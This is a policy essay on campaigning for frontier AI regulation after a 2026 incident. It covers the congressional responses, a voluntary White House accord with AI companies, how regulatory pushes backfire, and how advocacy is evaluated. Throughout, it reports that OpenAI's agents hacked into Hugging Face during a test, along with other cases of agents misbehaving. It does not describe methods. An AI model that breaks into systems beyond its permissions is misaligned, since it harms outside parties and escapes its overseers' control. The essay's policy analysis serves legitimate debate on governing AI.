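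Hawley's inquiry and the state investigations are more clearly responses to the breach. The states' interest is bipartisan. Iowa's Republican attorney general leads a group from 15 states, including Texas, Alabama and Utah, that is seeking information from OpenAI (Reuters, *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*).

The caucus's founders cite the incidents as evidence that Congress needs to understand AI risks better (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus*, 2026). They plan to bring developers, experts and officials together to brief members whenever a serious incident occurs. But many of the members were already active on AI. On 15 September, ten House members had asked their leaders to pass AI legislation, and six of them joined the caucus. Counting the co-chairs, eight of the caucus's 29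 members are Republicans, about a quarter of the number of Republicans needed to override a veto in the House.

### Why the breach did not produce a federal law

By the end of July the United States had a recognised problem and a drafted bill with sponsors from both parties, but it lacked willing leadership. President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax". On 14 September he argued that the government already had enough authority over AI companies and that new restrictions could help China, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. The FTC's investigation relies on existing consumer protection law, which gives some support to his claim about authority. But that law was not written to make developers test their models or report incidents.

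The ten members wrote that Congress "may not receive another warning shot". The House then went into recess until after the midterm elections, with Speaker Mike Johnson cancelling the last day of votes in mid-September, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

Supporters also disagreed about the solution. Hawley wanted companies to be liable for harm, Bernie Sanders wanted to pause advanced development, and Ted Lieu wanted a way to shut systems down. The ten members asked for progress on dozens of existing bills at once. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* names four of them, and one of those is about AI's environmental impact, which has little to do with agents breaking into computer systems. At a hearing on 30 September, several senators wanted more public reporting of incidents, but the session ended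 without agreement on next steps (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

The change of control in Congress in January may open a second policy window even without another incident. Under Birkland's two-year standard, the breach could still contribute to a law until July 2028. However, preparation cannot remove the president's power to veto it.

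### What to have ready, in order

**A drafted bill.** Cairney (2017) and other scholars stress having a solution ready before an issue gets attention, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) warns that the opportunity to act can pass before workable solutions have enough evidence behind them. A campaign should therefore fund the evidence early, for example by paying an auditor to try the proposed audit on a willing company. It also helps to write a short version of the bill, containing only the duties that legislators could pass without knowing exactly what caused the latest incident. Incident reporting is a good candidate.

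The **sponsor** should be a majority-party member of the committee that will handle the bill, with a partner from the other party. The campaign should ask both in advance what kind of event would prompt them to act, and whether the committee chair would give the bill a hearing. If the chair would not, the campaign will know while there is still time to work on the problem.

**The law should require developers to monitor for incidents and report them, including near misses.** An incident that nobody discloses cannot create an opportunity to regulate. The ten House members complained that the public learned only what companies chose to reveal. Companies can also miss incidents themselves. OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic found its three cases only by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. A 72-hour reporting deadline does little if it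 runs from discovery and the developer isn't looking for incidents. A definition that depends on deaths or property damage could exclude a serious breach that causes neither. Because this duty helps expose later incidents, it is worth passing on its own, in a state if necessary.

**Experts who can testify.** Chris Painter, METR's president, could appear at the September hearing because METR had examined the breach and had taken no payment from OpenAI for it. The examination still had serious limits. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI and focused on one week of activity. Hawley noted that they could not question the model involved in 95% of the attack. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat behind the House version of Sanders' bill, called the three researchers "hand-picked investigators". Before an incident, campaigners could press developers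 to accept standard terms for outside investigators, including access to the models and freedom to publish. Experts should also have their funding records in order and a lawyer to call, since the FTC plans to compel testimony from METR too.

**A plan for the first weeks.** In 2026 the independent assessment came about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Hawley's inquiry after seven, and the Senate hearing after ten. The House had left by then. A campaign that waits for a full investigation may therefore miss the legislative session, and one that doesn't wait may get the cause wrong. A sensible timetable deals with this in stages:

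1. In the first two days, check the facts and send legislators one page that separates what is confirmed from what is only alleged.
2. Within a week, have the sponsors announce the short bill, and offer briefings through the caucus.
3. Within a month, ask the committee chair for a hearing date and propose witnesses, including one who doubts the bill.
4. Before the next recess, seek a vote on reporting and access for investigators. Leave detailed safety requirements until the investigators have finished.

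A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much preparation might help. Suppose there is a 40% chance each year of an incident serious enough to create an opportunity to pass legislation. If an unprepared legislature passes binding rules after 5% of such incidents and a prepared one after 15%, preparation adds four percentage points to the yearly chance of a law. The gain shrinks to almost nothing if the head of government would block any bill.

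### How the preparation can fail

A bill can fit the last event too closely. Requiring stronger isolation for cybersecurity tests was the obvious rule after July, but it might not have covered the Australian case, which happened while an agent was looking for information. Lieu's shutdown bill has the opposite gap, since it excludes structured tests like the one in July. Drafters can catch such gaps by checking their text against a dozen different incidents, including some that have not happened yet, such as the theft of a model.

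The chance to pass a law after an incident can also end while people are still drafting it. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act came nearly four months after the original, when the current Congress had only about six weeks left. Settling the argument over state laws before July would have saved time.

Birkland describes how opponents of regulation try to delay action until alarm gives way to discussion of costs. They can also dispute what the event showed. Nuclear companies testified willingly after Three Mile Island, which had caused no visible damage, and argued that the accident proved their safety systems worked. An AI company could try the same argument if its agents broke into another firm without hurting anyone.

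Exaggeration makes it easier for a company to discredit legislators. Hawley wrote that there was evidence OpenAI "knew" its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue, but the assessment he cited did not establish when OpenAI found out. Six days later, the ten House members cited OpenAI's disclosure that it had been unaware of the hack for about a week. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had noticed other misbehaviour first, but a company's lawyer could use the difference to cast doubt on everything else the legislators say. If a campaign makes a mistake like this, it should tell every office it briefed about the error before the company does.

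### Relying on disasters

Some people find this approach distasteful because a campaign that plans around accidents gains politically when people are hurt, and might come to hope for an accident or do less to prevent one. Another objection is that the approach is undemocratic, because frightened legislators may accept measures they would reject after calm debate. Critics of the Patriot Act can point out that Congress passed a ready-made list of powers before anyone had investigated the attacks.

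The usual reply to the first objection is that preparing for an accident does not require wishing for one. Don Beyer, a co-chair of the new caucus, argues for acting sooner: "We can’t afford to wait for a major catastrophe". A campaign can show that it isn't hoping for an accident by pushing for its bill in quiet periods and by supporting measures that would make an incident less likely, even if they also make the bill harder to pass. Near-miss reporting helps because it lets legislators respond to a failure that harmed nobody.

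The democratic objection is harder to answer, because speed is the reason for preparing. Publishing the draft long before any incident would at least let opponents criticise it while people are calm. The law could also expire after two or three years unless legislators renew it, so that they can reconsider it once the investigation is complete. Supporters might lose a good law that way, but they would have a stronger claim that the public had agreed to it.

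## When a push for regulation backfires

A government that has become more inclined to regulate can still govern frontier AI worse than before. Ministers may accept a promise instead of a law, or a legislature may pass a law and then weaken it. A campaign can also turn AI into a partisan issue, give companies a chance to write the rules, or convince officials that their country must build powerful AI first.

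### A promise in place of a law

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The accord is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists what each company agreed to have:

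- controls that monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that hears from both the team and the auditor

The accord is not legally binding. It created no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets up no common auditor or single testing method, and that the companies will meet to agree on standards themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being "morally bound", as Krishnan reported. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company that lied to customers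 about keeping its promises, but the penalty would be for the lie, not for the unsafe model.

The companies agreed to the first deadlines after a meeting on 3 December. They would form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" hold a board committee review by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

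The danger is that officials will treat the problem as solved. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) reports experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less eager for strict environmental regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. The accord nearly meets that condition, since most of the leading American developers signed it, though Microsoft and Amazon did not.

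It is too early to say that the accord has replaced a law. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on the day of the signing that negotiations had already stalled, so the accord didn't cause the stall. Two days later, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican had blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill. The accord may have made it easier to object, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

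Private regulation can also support public regulation. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that companies regulate themselves better when they expect the government to step in if they don't, and that partnerships between companies and government can pool data on incidents. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in private solutions, but he calls the worry about crowding out public institutions "very warranted". The two studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found that when companies announce a change in their practices, public support for a law requiring that change can rise, possibly because people learn from the announcement that there is a problem. The effect depends on people's politics. In Egorov and Harstad's economic model, in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, self-regulation saves administrative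 costs but also causes delay.

A campaign should worry when legislators start citing the accord as a reason to postpone a scheduled hearing or vote. Its best response is probably to ask a sponsor to put the four commitments into a bill almost word for word and add penalties. The signatories would find this awkward to oppose because they promised to carry out the controls and audits "regardless of whether this is required" and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If all six hire auditors by the deadline, it also becomes harder to argue that nobody can audit a frontier model.

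### A law that shrank before it started

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law for private companies in May 2024. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), it required businesses that develop or use AI systems to take "reasonable care" to avoid discrimination. The law did not regulate frontier development, but it is a warning for people who want laws that do.

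Governor Jared Polis signed the act but asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They later postponed the start to the end of June 2026, which gave opponents more than two years to seek changes to the law before it protected anyone. Faveri and colleagues report that by October 2025 a task force was finishing proposed changes, with advice from affected businesses and consumer groups. Opponents also sued, and in May 2026, with lawsuits pending, the legislature replaced the act with a weaker one.

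A lawsuit can weaken a law without succeeding. Legislators don't know how much of the law a judge would uphold, so a compromise that ends the case can look safer than defending the original. But Colorado's task force was already at work, so some revision was likely anyway. Some of it may also have been justified, because a duty of "reasonable care" doesn't specify what a small employer has to do.

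Colorado's law showed signs of trouble the day Polis signed it. He had doubts, the start date was distant, and the text was expected to change. Illinois's frontier AI law also has a delayed start for one requirement, since companies don't need an independent audit until 2028. Its supporters should expect an attempt to remove the audits in 2027, and should keep enough money and staff to resist it. In new bills, drafters can make simple duties such as incident reporting start within months. They can also add a severability clause, which states that if a court strikes down one duty, the others should stay in force.

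### When one party owns the issue

If AI safety comes to be seen as a Democratic cause, Republicans whose votes are needed to pass a federal law could oppose a bill regardless of what it contains. Public alarm may then intensify the debate without leading to a law.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff looked at how this might happen in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). In December 2021 they invited 7,355 state legislators to answer a survey, and 129 in 44 states did, a response rate of about 2%. Legislators interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. Of the respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats. But they disagreed about the means, with 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less supportive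 of increasing the government's AI expertise, so even a bigger testing agency may divide the parties.

The study also followed AI laws through three state legislatures.

| State and year | What the law did | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened up algorithms that assess defendants before trial to public inspection | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Required employers to tell applicants, and get their consent, before AI analysed video interviews | Support from both parties |
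| Illinois, 2021 | Made some employers that use AI in hiring report applicants' race | Small group of Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Required insurers to test their pricing systems and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused some purchases of facial recognition and set interim rules | Support from both parties |

Idaho's bill originally required proof that the algorithms were free of bias. When opponents denied that there was any racial bias, the Republican sponsor settled for requiring transparency, and everyone voted for the bill. In Colorado's debate over its insurance bill, industry groups opposed civil rights and consumer groups, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics spoke or wrote in favour of the state's facial recognition bill, and some of the Republicans who had fought the insurance bill supported it.

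Jacobson and colleagues conclude that bipartisan votes are more likely when AI looks like a new problem, when the law uses light tools such as notification, and when neutral experts testify. They studied only laws that passed, so the cases can't show whether these features save bills that would otherwise fail. They suspect that agreement on light tools may be a "pseudo-consensus" that breaks down when someone proposes stronger ones.

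The bills of 2026 only partly fit this account. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, is the kind of light measure that should appeal to both parties if the study is right. It would ask a federal standards agency to write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But several much tougher proposals also had support from both parties. The FRONTIER Act includes audits and emergency powers to suspend a model, and half of its original sponsors were Republicans. The Senate negotiations, which involved the Republican majority leader, produced a draft with a legal duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Nobody in the Illinois House voted against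 annual audits.

Tough rules on catastrophic risk don't necessarily divide the parties, perhaps because neither had a long-standing position on AI agents breaking into computers. The federal evidence is weak, though, since no frontier AI bill has yet had a floor vote in Congress.

Some of the sharpest conflict over AI regulation in 2026 was among Republicans. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent. The bill then died in the Senate. In June Fiefia unseated a sitting Republican senator with 69.5% of the primary vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). His win suggests that a Republican can defy the White House on AI and still win a primary, though one result doesn't prove that Republican voters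 want AI rules.

Polarisation would first show up as a growing gap between the parties on the same poll question, or as Republican sponsors leaving a bill whose text hadn't changed. Republicans would see regulation as a Democratic issue if House Democrats used their new majority to pass a bill alone, as they may be tempted to do. A campaign can reduce the risk by signing up a Republican sponsor before it announces anything, inviting technical witnesses, and presenting rogue agents as a new problem, which they are. But groups that fight discrimination by AI can then reasonably complain that the campaign is leaving out the harm they care about.

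### Rules the companies can live with

On 30 September Senator Josh Hawley complained that AI executives who had called for regulation also wanted an antitrust exemption and a role in writing the rules. "No to them writing the regulations," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

The strongest argument about regulatory capture doesn't depend on anyone lying. Frontier developers know more about their models than any official, so legislators ask them which safety tests are practical, and the developers describe the tests they already run. A law based on those answers requires almost nothing new of them, makes a newcomer build the same compliance department, and lets legislators announce that they have dealt with the problem. Public alarm makes this worse because a legislator in a hurry will rely on whoever has a draft bill ready.

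In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that would damage start-ups. There is some evidence that Anthropic seeks rules that suit it. It endorsed California's SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish a safety plan, something Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. It has also funded a group that spends on pro-regulation candidates. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied that Anthropic had supported the law's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue. This is a good answer about start-ups, but it doesn't address the complaint that the law required little of Anthropic. Still, Anthropic doesn't seem to have captured the federal government, which put export controls on its models and removed its former employee Collin Burns from the federal testing centre.

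OpenAI's critics say it supports regulation in general but opposes each specific bill. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models. The next year OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that such rules should be federal. The critics' claim is easy to test now that Congress has several bills before it, because OpenAI could endorse one that would require something it doesn't already do.

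The best-documented recent case of industry influence involves an executive order Trump signed in June 2026. A draft had asked developers to give the government access to advanced models 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it in late May but delayed after objections from the industry and from Sacks, according to an adviser quoted by PPC Land (2026). The signed order asked for about a month (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it (Fortune, 2026), but this doesn't show that any of them had asked for the shorter period.

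In this case industry pressure made a rule lighter for everyone, so it isn't an example of big companies using a heavy rule to keep small ones out. None of the frontier laws passed so far is a clear example of that either, because their revenue thresholds exempt small companies. The more realistic worry is therefore that a law will look strong but be weak.

A bill deserves closer scrutiny if its definitions match a company's own safety policy or if it leaves standards to a body made up of the companies. Legislators can ask companies for facts, let somebody else set the thresholds, and publish any wording that a company suggests. They can also include at least one duty that no developer yet meets. Hawley prefers liability, under which companies would pay for harm caused by AI agents they had designed recklessly. A court would then judge their conduct, so companies would have less chance to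 write the standard, but courts usually act after the harm has occurred.

His objection to all cooperation between companies may go too far. In September, Amodei, Altman and other industry leaders called for a slower pace, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the alleged coordination. Competitors may need legal permission to slow down together, which Congress could grant for named safety purposes, under supervision and for a limited time.

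### Racing for it

An official who hears that AI could soon overpower any government may conclude that her own government should get such AI first. If so, a campaign that convinces officials that AI is powerful, but not that nobody can control it, could speed up the development its organizers wanted to restrain.

Evidence that governments are racing is easy to find. The Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI directed the government to lead in developing safe AI and to use AI for national security, according to the summary in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*. Trump's strategy is called "Winning the Race", and the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026) describes a hearing on how to build on it. In October 2026, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World".

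The claim that safety advocacy makes governments race is conjecture for now, because none of these documents shows that safety warnings caused the race. Governments have other reasons to want the lead, including economic growth and fear of China. Trump is an especially poor example of an official whom safety advocates frightened into racing, because he calls the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax". Better evidence would be a memo or testimony in which an official said that a warning about extreme risk had led her to speed up a programme.

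In a letter he signed in 1939, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb and asked him to speed up American research. The United States later built a bomb, so the warning worked as intended, though people sometimes cite it as one that backfired.

The British campaign against superintelligence gives a milder hint of how a push for regulation can backfire. Luciana Berger, who leads it in the House of Lords, also wants more investment in British AI, which shows how easily concern about AI can become an argument for building more of it.

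An advocate can watch for officials who repeat the claim that AI will be immensely powerful but leave out that its builders may lose control of it. It helps to ask at the end of a briefing what the official now wants to do. If the answer is a national computing programme, the advocate should explain why being first wouldn't protect a country from a system its own developers couldn't control, and then ask for a rule that binds those developers.

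### Deciding which weak law to refuse

A campaign should decide which laws it would turn down before the last days of a negotiation, when almost any law can look better than none. An example with invented numbers shows what the decision depends on. Suppose a strong federal law would cover everything in the existing state laws and be worth 10, while a weak one would be worth 3 and the state laws are worth 2. If the campaign blocks the weak law, it has a 30% chance of getting the strong one later. The chance falls to 10% if it accepts the weak law, because Congress would have moved on to other issues.

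| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Block the weak law | 30% × 10 + 70% × 2 | 4.4 |
| Accept it, and it cancels the state laws | 10% × 10 + 90% × 3 | 3.7 |
| Accept it, and the state laws survive | 10% × 10 + 90% × 5 | 5.5 |

The same weak duties are worth accepting in one case and refusing in the other. Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely, but writing them down reveals whether colleagues disagree about the law itself or about the chance of a better one. The campaign can then work through five steps:

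1. **Describe what would happen without the law**, including which state laws would stay in force and when the next real chance of a federal one would come.
2. **Separate what the bill leaves out from what it takes away.** A later legislature can add a missing audit, but it is much harder to win back a power that states have lost, or to withdraw a legal immunity once companies rely on it.
3. **Write the refusal as one sentence that a stranger could apply to a bill.** Ted Lieu's refusal to accept a federal ceiling nearly meets this test. Alan Butler's request that Congress match the strongest state protections is harder to apply, because people will disagree about which are strongest.
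4. **Try the sentence on real texts**, such as the July version of the FRONTIER Act, Trahan's November rewrite and a bill that simply copied the White House accord. If it rejects all three, the campaign may be asking for something no Congress would pass. If it accepts all three, it isn't a limit.
5. **Tell the sponsor before bargaining starts, and agree who may change the limit and for what reason.** A new incident or a change in the vote count would be a good reason, and the fear of going home with nothing would not.

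## Measuring whether an intervention worked

Congress has never passed a frontier AI law, so nobody can compare successful campaigns for one with failed campaigns. When a law does pass somewhere, many groups will have worked on it, and credit is hard to divide. Suppose two groups persuade the same committee chair, and either could have done it alone. If one had done nothing, the bill would still have passed, so each group has a counterfactual effect of zero, even though together they changed the result. If the chair needed to hear from both, each group can truthfully claim credit for the whole law, and a funder who adds up the claims in their annual reports will count it twice.

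In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, Teles and Schmitt (2011) use two American campaigns to show that a campaign's result is weak evidence of how well it was run. Supporters of health care reform and supporters of a cap on carbon emissions both worked for many years, agreed on a policy in advance and courted businesses. Congress passed the health law in 2010, but the climate bill failed in the Senate. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck".

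Opponents also adapt, so a tactic that works this year may fail once they copy it. Teles and Schmitt write that flooding Congress with phone calls became nearly useless once everyone did it. That is probably too strong, since Bergan and Cole later found that constituents' calls influenced state legislators in Michigan.

An issue can stall for a decade and then move in a month, so a funder who demands progress every year may drop a group just before its chance comes. Even after a law passes, it takes time to see whether it will last. Teles and Schmitt point to the American tax reform of 1986, which looked momentous but was undone over the following years.

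In *Lobbying Influence* (2013), the political scientist David Lowery asked why studies of lobbying so often find no effect when most people assume it works. One possible reason is that researchers look at the wrong stage of the legislative process. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) used records of the positions organisations took on bills in Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin. Lobbying did not win the votes of committee members, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda, which a study of committee votes alone would have missed. Lobbying on opposite sides can also cancel out. If one side raises a bill's chances by ten percentage points and the other lowers them by ten, the total effect is zero, but if either side stopped, the bill's chances would move ten points against it.

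Teles and Schmitt conclude that evaluating advocacy is a craft that depends on trained judgment. They recommend that funders judge a whole set of grants over many years, and judge organisations by how well they adapt instead of by whether each project met its targets. This is sensible for a foundation with experienced staff and a long horizon, but trained judgment is hard to check, and in a field as small as AI policy the evaluator may well be a friend of the people she evaluates. Teles and Schmitt warn that people assess their friends too generously and their competitors too harshly. In a reply in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, advocacy evaluators agreed that the work is hard but said they had tools besides randomised trials. They help clients write down how they expect change to happen, then later check which assumption was wrong.

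### A ladder of outcomes

Most groups report what they can count. It helps to place each claim on a scale from holding a meeting to a regulator acting against a company.

| Outcome | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | An office gave the group some of its time | Whether anyone's view changed |
| Public statement | A politician will put her name to a position | Whether she already held it, and whether she would vote for a particular text |
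| Bill or amendment | A legislator will defend specific legal wording | Whether a committee will take it up |
| Recorded vote | Legislators took a side on a particular text | Whether the campaign moved them, and whether they expected the text to pass |
| Law | Nobody with the power to stop the measure did so | Whether it will survive until its duties start |
| Enforcement | A regulator used its powers on a developer | Whether the developer changed anything that matters |

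An outcome closer to regulation, such as a new law, is better evidence that a government is regulating, but it isn't better evidence that a particular group caused it. A group can usually show that it arranged a meeting, but almost never that it caused a law.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an American group that wanted the government to license powerful models, closed for lack of money. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, by a former staff member, counts more than 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years and eight briefings that reached over 150 staffers. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three offices accepted its edits to their draft legislation. On whether all this had an impact, the former staff member writes that "we don't really know". The edits are the best evidence of these because anyone with both drafts could compare them. But they improved bills that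 the offices were already writing, so they don't show that CAIP made Congress more inclined to pass one.

ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, makes claims at several levels. Andrea Miotti's summary of its impact report (2026) lists 279 lawmakers briefed by March 2026, two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. It also lists more than 160,000 messages to lawmakers and 14 videos by creators with over 20 million subscribers combined. The messages and videos belong below the bottom of the ladder because they show what ControlAI's supporters and partners did, not how any official responded. The subscriber count also doesn't show how many people watched the videos. The Canadian hearings rank higher than a meeting because a committee had to agree to hold them, but they don't bind anyone.

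A step toward regulation isn't always progress. Teles and Schmitt warn that a modest law can let politicians feel they have dealt with a problem, and that an early victory can mobilize opponents. A funder who pays for each step may therefore encourage a group to take a small win that makes a larger one harder.

### Field experiments

A field experiment requires a long list of officials, a random draw to decide whom to approach, and an outcome that researchers can record in the same way for everyone. Suppose 8% of legislators would cosponsor a bill without a briefing and 13% would with one, roughly what Zelizer found for veterans' bills. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need nearly 600 legislators in each group, and Congress has only 535 members. Zelizer managed with 76 legislators because he could randomise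 over 16 bills, but a campaign for one frontier AI law has only one bill to work with.

Experiments can also miss effects that spread from one politician to another. ControlAI says its supporters introduced their colleagues to the campaign. If some of those colleagues had been in a comparison group, they would have signed too, and the briefings would have looked less effective than they were. Researchers can reduce this problem by randomising whole groups of politicians who work closely together, but this leaves fewer units to compare.

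Measuring the wrong outcome can lead to the opposite conclusion about whether an intervention worked. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) describes a study by Levine and Kline that sent emails about climate change to 101,451 people. Some emails had an extra paragraph about the threat to the reader's food or health. The extra paragraph moved opinion towards environmental protection, but it cut the number of people who signed a petition by 15% when it was about food and 13% when it was about health. If the organisers had measured only opinion, they would have adopted a message that reduced signatures.

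Groups can run experiments like this on their own supporters at little cost. Magee also reports a trial by Hahrie Han with the 3,750 members of a health care group. After a standard email, 3.7% signed a pledge, compared with 11.0% after an email that repeated something the member had written in an earlier survey. A frontier AI campaign could use the same design to learn how to get more signatures from its members, but it would still have to find out whether the signatures influence legislators.

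### Comparison with similar campaigns

When randomising is impossible, an evaluator can compare a campaign with similar ones. In the most detailed attempt for AI policy, a post by lgonza and a co-author, they compare ControlAI's work in Britain with eight other British campaigns. They conclude that ControlAI is among the fastest and most efficient of the nine.

ControlAI gathered 125 signatories in 16 months, or 94 a year. About three staff worked on the campaign, which gives the post's headline figure of 31 signatories per staff member per year. The table applies the same calculation to the six other campaigns that sought support from parliamentarians, using the post's figures.

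| Campaign | Support counted | Per year | Per parliamentary staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 members of UK and devolved legislatures | 94 | 31 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | 45 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 87 | 17–29 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against net zero policies | About 50 signatories of open letters | 17 | 8–33 |
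| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs who signed a motion | 118 | 6–12 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 MPs at its peak | 9 | 2–3 |
| Results UK, on international development | 375 members of parliamentary groups | 9 | 1–2 |

The ranges reflect uncertainty about how many staff each campaign had. Zero Hour's range runs from well below ControlAI's figure to well above it, so the post's claim that ControlAI recruited more supporters per staff member is uncertain. The table leaves out two campaigns that sought support from other groups. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months, and Greenpeace collected pledges from voters. By the same arithmetic, the councillor pledge gained at least 2,300 signatures per staff member per year, which mostly shows that the measure is a poor way to compare different kinds of request.

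ControlAI's lead also depends on who counts as a parliamentarian. Its total includes 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, while Zero Hour's covers only Westminster. ControlAI has 93 signatories at Westminster, or 23 per staff member per year. About 46 of them are MPs, or roughly 12 per staff member per year, which is less than the People's Pledge achieved on any estimate of its staff size. These narrower counts are slightly unfair to ControlAI because its staff also spent time on the people excluded. Counting from September 2024, when García Martínez says the briefings began, would lower all of ControlAI's rates further.

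The post says the People's Pledge needed far more resources than ControlAI, but the staff numbers it gives don't support that. It lists four to six staff in total for the People's Pledge and nine to fifteen for ControlAI. Staff numbers are an incomplete measure, since some of ControlAI's people worked on other countries or on the media, and the People's Pledge also had a wealthy chairman and an early endorsement from Boris Johnson.

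The writers disclose their ties to ControlAI, which had the chance to comment on the draft, and they publish their figures, so anyone can redo the calculations. But they also made the judgments hardest to check, such as rating ControlAI's request "high" in commitment and finding that it started with none of six advantages, including existing public support. That finding may be true of extinction risk, but the statement also asks for binding regulation, which a large majority of the British public already wanted and Labour had already promised.

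According to the post, all eight comparison campaigns were well known and relatively successful. This makes the test of speed harder for ControlAI, because the set leaves out campaigns that collected only a few signatures before ending. It also makes the set useless for estimating how often signatures lead to a law, because that estimate would have to include campaigns that failed.

The campaigns also asked for different levels of commitment. Most of the Big Ask's 412 names required little, because MPs were adding them to an Early Day Motion, a short text that Parliament seldom debates. mySociety's *New to TheyWorkForYou* reports that signatures on these motions have since fallen by almost half, while open letters have gained from social media and from having no word limit. The number of names on a 2005 motion is therefore not directly comparable to the number on a 2026 public statement.

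Signature counts are a poor measure of whether a campaign changes the law. The post compares ControlAI with eight other campaigns and credits two with contributing to a major change, the Big Ask to the Climate Change Act and the People's Pledge to the Brexit referendum. Zero Hour has nearly twice as many signatures as ControlAI but has not achieved anything comparable. Campaigns can also lose supporters. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election.

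The comparison still shows that a group with no contacts in Parliament collected MPs' signatures about as quickly as some well-connected groups, which is a smaller but useful finding. A better comparison would include every British campaign that began asking MPs for signatures in a given period, even those that failed. Someone outside the movement would then sort the requests by difficulty before seeing the results.

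### Process tracing

In process tracing, an investigator writes down each step in a causal explanation and looks for evidence that would distinguish that explanation from its rivals. The method suits single cases, as most campaigns are.

CAIP's record contains a good test case. CAIP endorsed Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman from New Jersey, after he pledged to give AI safety priority. Kean later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments, in language that the former staff member thinks echoed CAIP's survey of candidates. Kean's office may have read the survey, kept the wording and used it in the letter. Alternatively, CAIP and Kean's office may both have borrowed the wording from the companies' published promises.

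The investigator could proceed in this order:

1. Check the dates. If Kean's staff had drafted the letter before they saw the survey, the story is false. If the survey came first, the story has survived but has little new support.
2. Search for the shared phrases in older documents. Finding them in a company's own pledge would make the rival explanation more likely.
3. Ask the staffer who wrote the letter where the wording came from, before mentioning CAIP.
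4. Look for an email or draft that shows somebody copying from the survey. This would nearly settle the matter, but failing to find one would prove little, because offices rarely share such things.
5. Ask whether Kean would have sent a similar letter anyway.

The same approach could test whether Alex Sobel's amendment led to the powers over AI companies that the British government proposed in October 2026, after the breach of Hugging Face. Researchers could check departmental papers from between March and early July for evidence that officials were already working on such a clause. If they were, the breach can't have started the work, and Sobel's amendment becomes a more plausible cause.

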